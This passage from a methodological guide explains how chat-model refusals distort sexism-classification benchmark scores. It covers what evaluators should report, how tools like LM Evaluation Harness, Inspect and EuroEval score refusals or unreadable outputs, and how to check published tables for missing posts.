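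### When space is short

Four entries are indispensable:

- the exact model and system prompt
- refusals by gold label
- the scoring rule
- the full-set precision and recall

Readers can work out most of the other results from the last three if they know the size of each class. Model A's recall of 0.510 means it flagged 153 of the 300 sexist posts. Its precision of 0.695 means it flagged 153 / 0.695 = 220 posts in total, so 67 were false alarms. Adding the 120 and 30 refusals gives the whole confusion matrix, and with it the answered-only score, the coverage and the bounds. Three decimal places help because rounding precision to 0.70 changes the total by one post. If some outputs are unreadable for other reasons, the evaluator should also give those counts by gold label.

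Readers can't work out which model and system prompt a study used unless it reports them, and Llama 2's results on XSTest show how much a system prompt can change the refusal rate.

### Wording the claim

A results section can claim a difference in behaviour or a difference in ability. This sentence claims only a difference in behaviour:

> With the same prompt, Model A flagged 51% of the sexist posts and refused 40%, while Model B flagged 76% and refused none.

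A comparison of two models needs refusal counts from a hand-checked detector, the same prompt for both models, and an uncertainty interval for the difference. The false-alarm rates should be reported alongside it. If the comparison makes no claim about how a model would have labelled the posts it refused, it doesn't need forced labels for those posts.

This sentence claims a difference in ability, again with invented numbers:

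> When both models had to label every post, Model B flagged 76% of the sexist posts and Model A flagged 62% (difference 14 points, 95% interval 7 to 21). Each model wrongly flagged about 10% of the posts that weren't sexist.

A comparison of the two models needs a constrained run of both on all the posts. The forced labels should also closely match each model's free-text labels on the posts it answered. A second wording of the prompt is worth testing too, because Reiter and colleagues' results depended so much on the design of the task. Even then, the evidence wouldn't show that Model A can't recognise sexism, because caution can also lead a model to choose "not sexist".

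Without a constrained run, the evaluator can sometimes use the bounds to rule out refusals as the explanation for a gap in recall. If A had refused only 6 of the 300 sexist posts, labelling them could have raised its recall by at most two points, so refusals couldn't explain a 14-point gap. With 120 refusals, A's recall could have been as high as 0.91, so the evaluator needs more evidence to support the claim about ability.

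The choice of verb also matters, because "flagged" and "labelled" describe a model's outputs, while "detected", "recognised" and "failed to understand" imply that the model has or lacks an ability.

### What evaluation software does with an unreadable answer

Some evaluators never choose a scoring rule because their software already applies one.

The LM Evaluation Harness, open-source software from the research group EleutherAI, can score labels in two ways. According to its *Concepts & Architecture* documentation, the software uses label-probability scoring for multiple-choice tasks, so the model can't refuse. In a free-text task, the model writes a response and the software extracts an answer from it.

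lm-evaluation-harness' *Scoring & Metrics* lists accuracy as a default metric for multiple-choice tasks, which is a poor choice for unbalanced benchmarks such as EDOS. Free-text tasks have no default metric, so whoever sets up the task decides how refusals count. In a worked example in lm-evaluation-harness' *Custom Metrics & Filters*, an output without a number becomes an empty string and scores zero. Two results from the harness on the same dataset may therefore treat refusals quite differently, and "we used the LM Evaluation Harness" doesn't tell readers which rule applied.

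The harness can also apply several extraction rules to the same outputs and print a separate result for each, as lm-evaluation-harness' *Filters* explains. If a strict parser and a lenient one give very different results, many outputs probably aren't bare labels.

*Standard Scorers*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes scorers in AISI's evaluation software, Inspect, that search a model's output for an answer pattern. If they find none, they mark the output incorrect and record a code for the reason, either a blank output or an invalid format. An evaluator can count these codes afterwards, but refusals and format errors share a code, so somebody still has to read the outputs to tell them apart.

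Inspect has a different rule for judge models. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* says that if the software can't read the judge's verdict, the item gets no score and is left out of the metric. This is reasonable because the fault isn't in the tested model's output. But if the judge refuses to assess offensive text, the average could leave out the most offensive posts.

Several of Inspect's ready-made scorers are also unsuitable for the labels "sexist" and "not sexist":

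- `includes()` looks for the gold label anywhere in the output, so "Not sexist" counts as correct when the gold label is "sexist". So does a refusal that mentions sexist content.
- `match()` looks for the gold label at the end of the output by default, so "Not sexist" passes again.
- `f1()` measures the overlap between words, not the F1 of a class. If the gold label is "sexist", the output "not sexist" has a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1, so the wrong answer scores 0.67.

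The `exact()` scorer avoids these errors because it requires the whole output to match the label. However, it scores both written refusals and wrong labels as zero, and does not record why.

EuroEval, a benchmark for European languages, was originally called ScandEval. *Encoder vs Decoder* (Nielsen, Enevoldsen and Schneider-Kamp, 2024) describes how the benchmark tests chat models on tasks such as labelling the sentiment of tweets. The prompt includes labelled examples, and each test runs ten times, with new examples and a resampled test set each time.

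For classification, EuroEval can read the label from the model's token probabilities. Version 15.7.0, released in 2025, added a fallback for when this fails, according to the release notes in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of euroeval*. The fallback picks the label with the smallest edit distance from the written output, which is the label that needs the fewest changes to match it. A refusal would presumably also get a label this way, based on the wording of the refusal instead of the post. The same version stopped using token probabilities for reasoning models, so they may need the fallback most. EuroEval has since reached version 16, and the rule may have changed.

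The release notes also give a good reason to report the software version. Version 14.1.2 fixed an error in how labels appeared in the prompt's examples for base models, and its notes recommended retesting models evaluated since version 14.0.0.

| Software and setting | Unreadable output | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| LM Evaluation Harness, multiple choice | Can't occur | The most probable label always counts |
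| LM Evaluation Harness, free text | Depends on the task's settings | No single rule |
| Inspect, answer patterns | Incorrect, with a reason code | Refusals count as errors |
| Inspect, unreadable verdict from a judge | No score | The item drops out |
| EuroEval 15.7.0, when probabilities give no label | Nearest label by edit distance | A refusal probably gets an arbitrary label |

For other software, such as Stanford University's HELM, a quick way to find the rule is to score a few made-up outputs, including a right label, a wrong label, a blank, and a refusal that contains the word "sexist". In shared tasks such as EXIST, teams usually submit finished labels, so a team may have replaced its model's refusals with labels before scoring. Readers can look for that rule in the team's own paper.

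### Checking the arithmetic of a published table

When a paper gives no refusal rate, its other numbers sometimes reveal that posts are missing. If it reports precision, recall and accuracy, and the size of each class is known, a reader can calculate what the accuracy should be:

false alarms = recall × sexist posts × (1 / precision − 1)

implied accuracy = 1 − (missed sexist posts + false alarms) / all posts

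Suppose a paper reports only Model A's answered-only scores, with a precision of 0.695, a recall of 0.850 and an accuracy of 0.889. The full benchmark has 300 sexist and 700 harmless posts, so this recall would mean 45 missed posts, and the precision would mean about 112 false alarms. Accuracy would then be 1 − 157 / 1,000 = 0.843. The published accuracy is well above that, so the scores can't come from the full benchmark.

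This check works only if the model refused the two classes at different rates. It also misses refusals that the script counted as "not sexist", because every post then has a label and the numbers match. Gaps of a point or less may be due to rounding.

### Patterns that may point to refusals

Low recall with high precision may mean that refusals were counted as "not sexist", the rule that lowered Model A's recall but not its precision. But a model may also have low recall because it applies a narrower definition of sexism than the annotators did. Roy and Shrivastava's trained classifier, which can't refuse, has the same pattern on EDOS. Refusals are a more likely cause if recall is lowest for explicit threats and slurs, which should be among the easiest posts to label. Readers can ask a paper's authors for recall by category and the number of unreadable outputs in each class.

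A larger model may score below a smaller one from the same family because it refuses more, as the largest Llama 2 did in the test with names. Refusals don't explain one such gap in FineMuSe. On the TikTok and BitChute videos, Llama 3 70B had a macro F1 of 39.8 for the four types of sexism, compared with 47.6 for the 8B model. When De Grazia and colleagues excluded unreadable outputs and videos that the model hadn't labelled sexist, the gap grew, with the 70B model scoring 42.2 and the 8B model 54.2.

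The two "valid" scores cover different videos, so they aren't strictly comparable. Still, refusals are an unlikely cause of the larger model's lower score, because removing them should have helped it catch up. The 70B model was also far more accurate at deciding whether a video was sexist. Its errors seem to come from choosing the types of sexism, and scores for each type would show which ones. In other tables, a larger model may score below a smaller one by chance on a small test set, so readers should ask for a confidence interval and for both models' scores on the posts they both answered.

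The most surprising pattern is when a chat model scores below its own base model, because base models usually do badly on tasks that require following instructions. In the LALA benchmark, the two base models showed almost none of the skills tested, and their post-trained versions did much better. Refusals could reverse this order on offensive text. But Foster and colleagues also cite a finding that instruction tuning can lower scores on MultiBLiMP, a grammar benchmark. Refusals can't explain those lower scores, because MultiBLiMP compares the probabilities of sentences.

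The comparison may also be unfair. The base model may have been given worked examples or scored on its label probabilities, while the chat model had to answer in free text. The evaluator may also have left out the template the chat model expects. The authors should be able to say whether both models had the same prompt and scoring method.

### What to request from the authors

The raw outputs with post IDs are the most useful thing to request. With these and the gold labels, a reader can count refusals, apply any scoring rule and find errors in the parser. With the exact prompt, model revision and parsing code, a reader can repeat the run. If the authors can't share offensive text, the IDs and outputs are often enough, though some outputs may quote the posts. If they kept no outputs, they may still have a confusion matrix with a column for posts without a predicted label.

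With an open-weight model, a reader can also test for refusals without the authors' help by giving the same version of the model the published prompt with 100 randomly chosen sexist posts. If the model refuses none of them, its true refusal rate on such posts is probably below 3%, by the rule of thumb that the upper 95% limit after zero events in n trials is about 3/n. Refusals of sexist posts would then be too rare to explain a large gap in recall. If the model refuses 30, readers need a refusal rate to interpret the published score.
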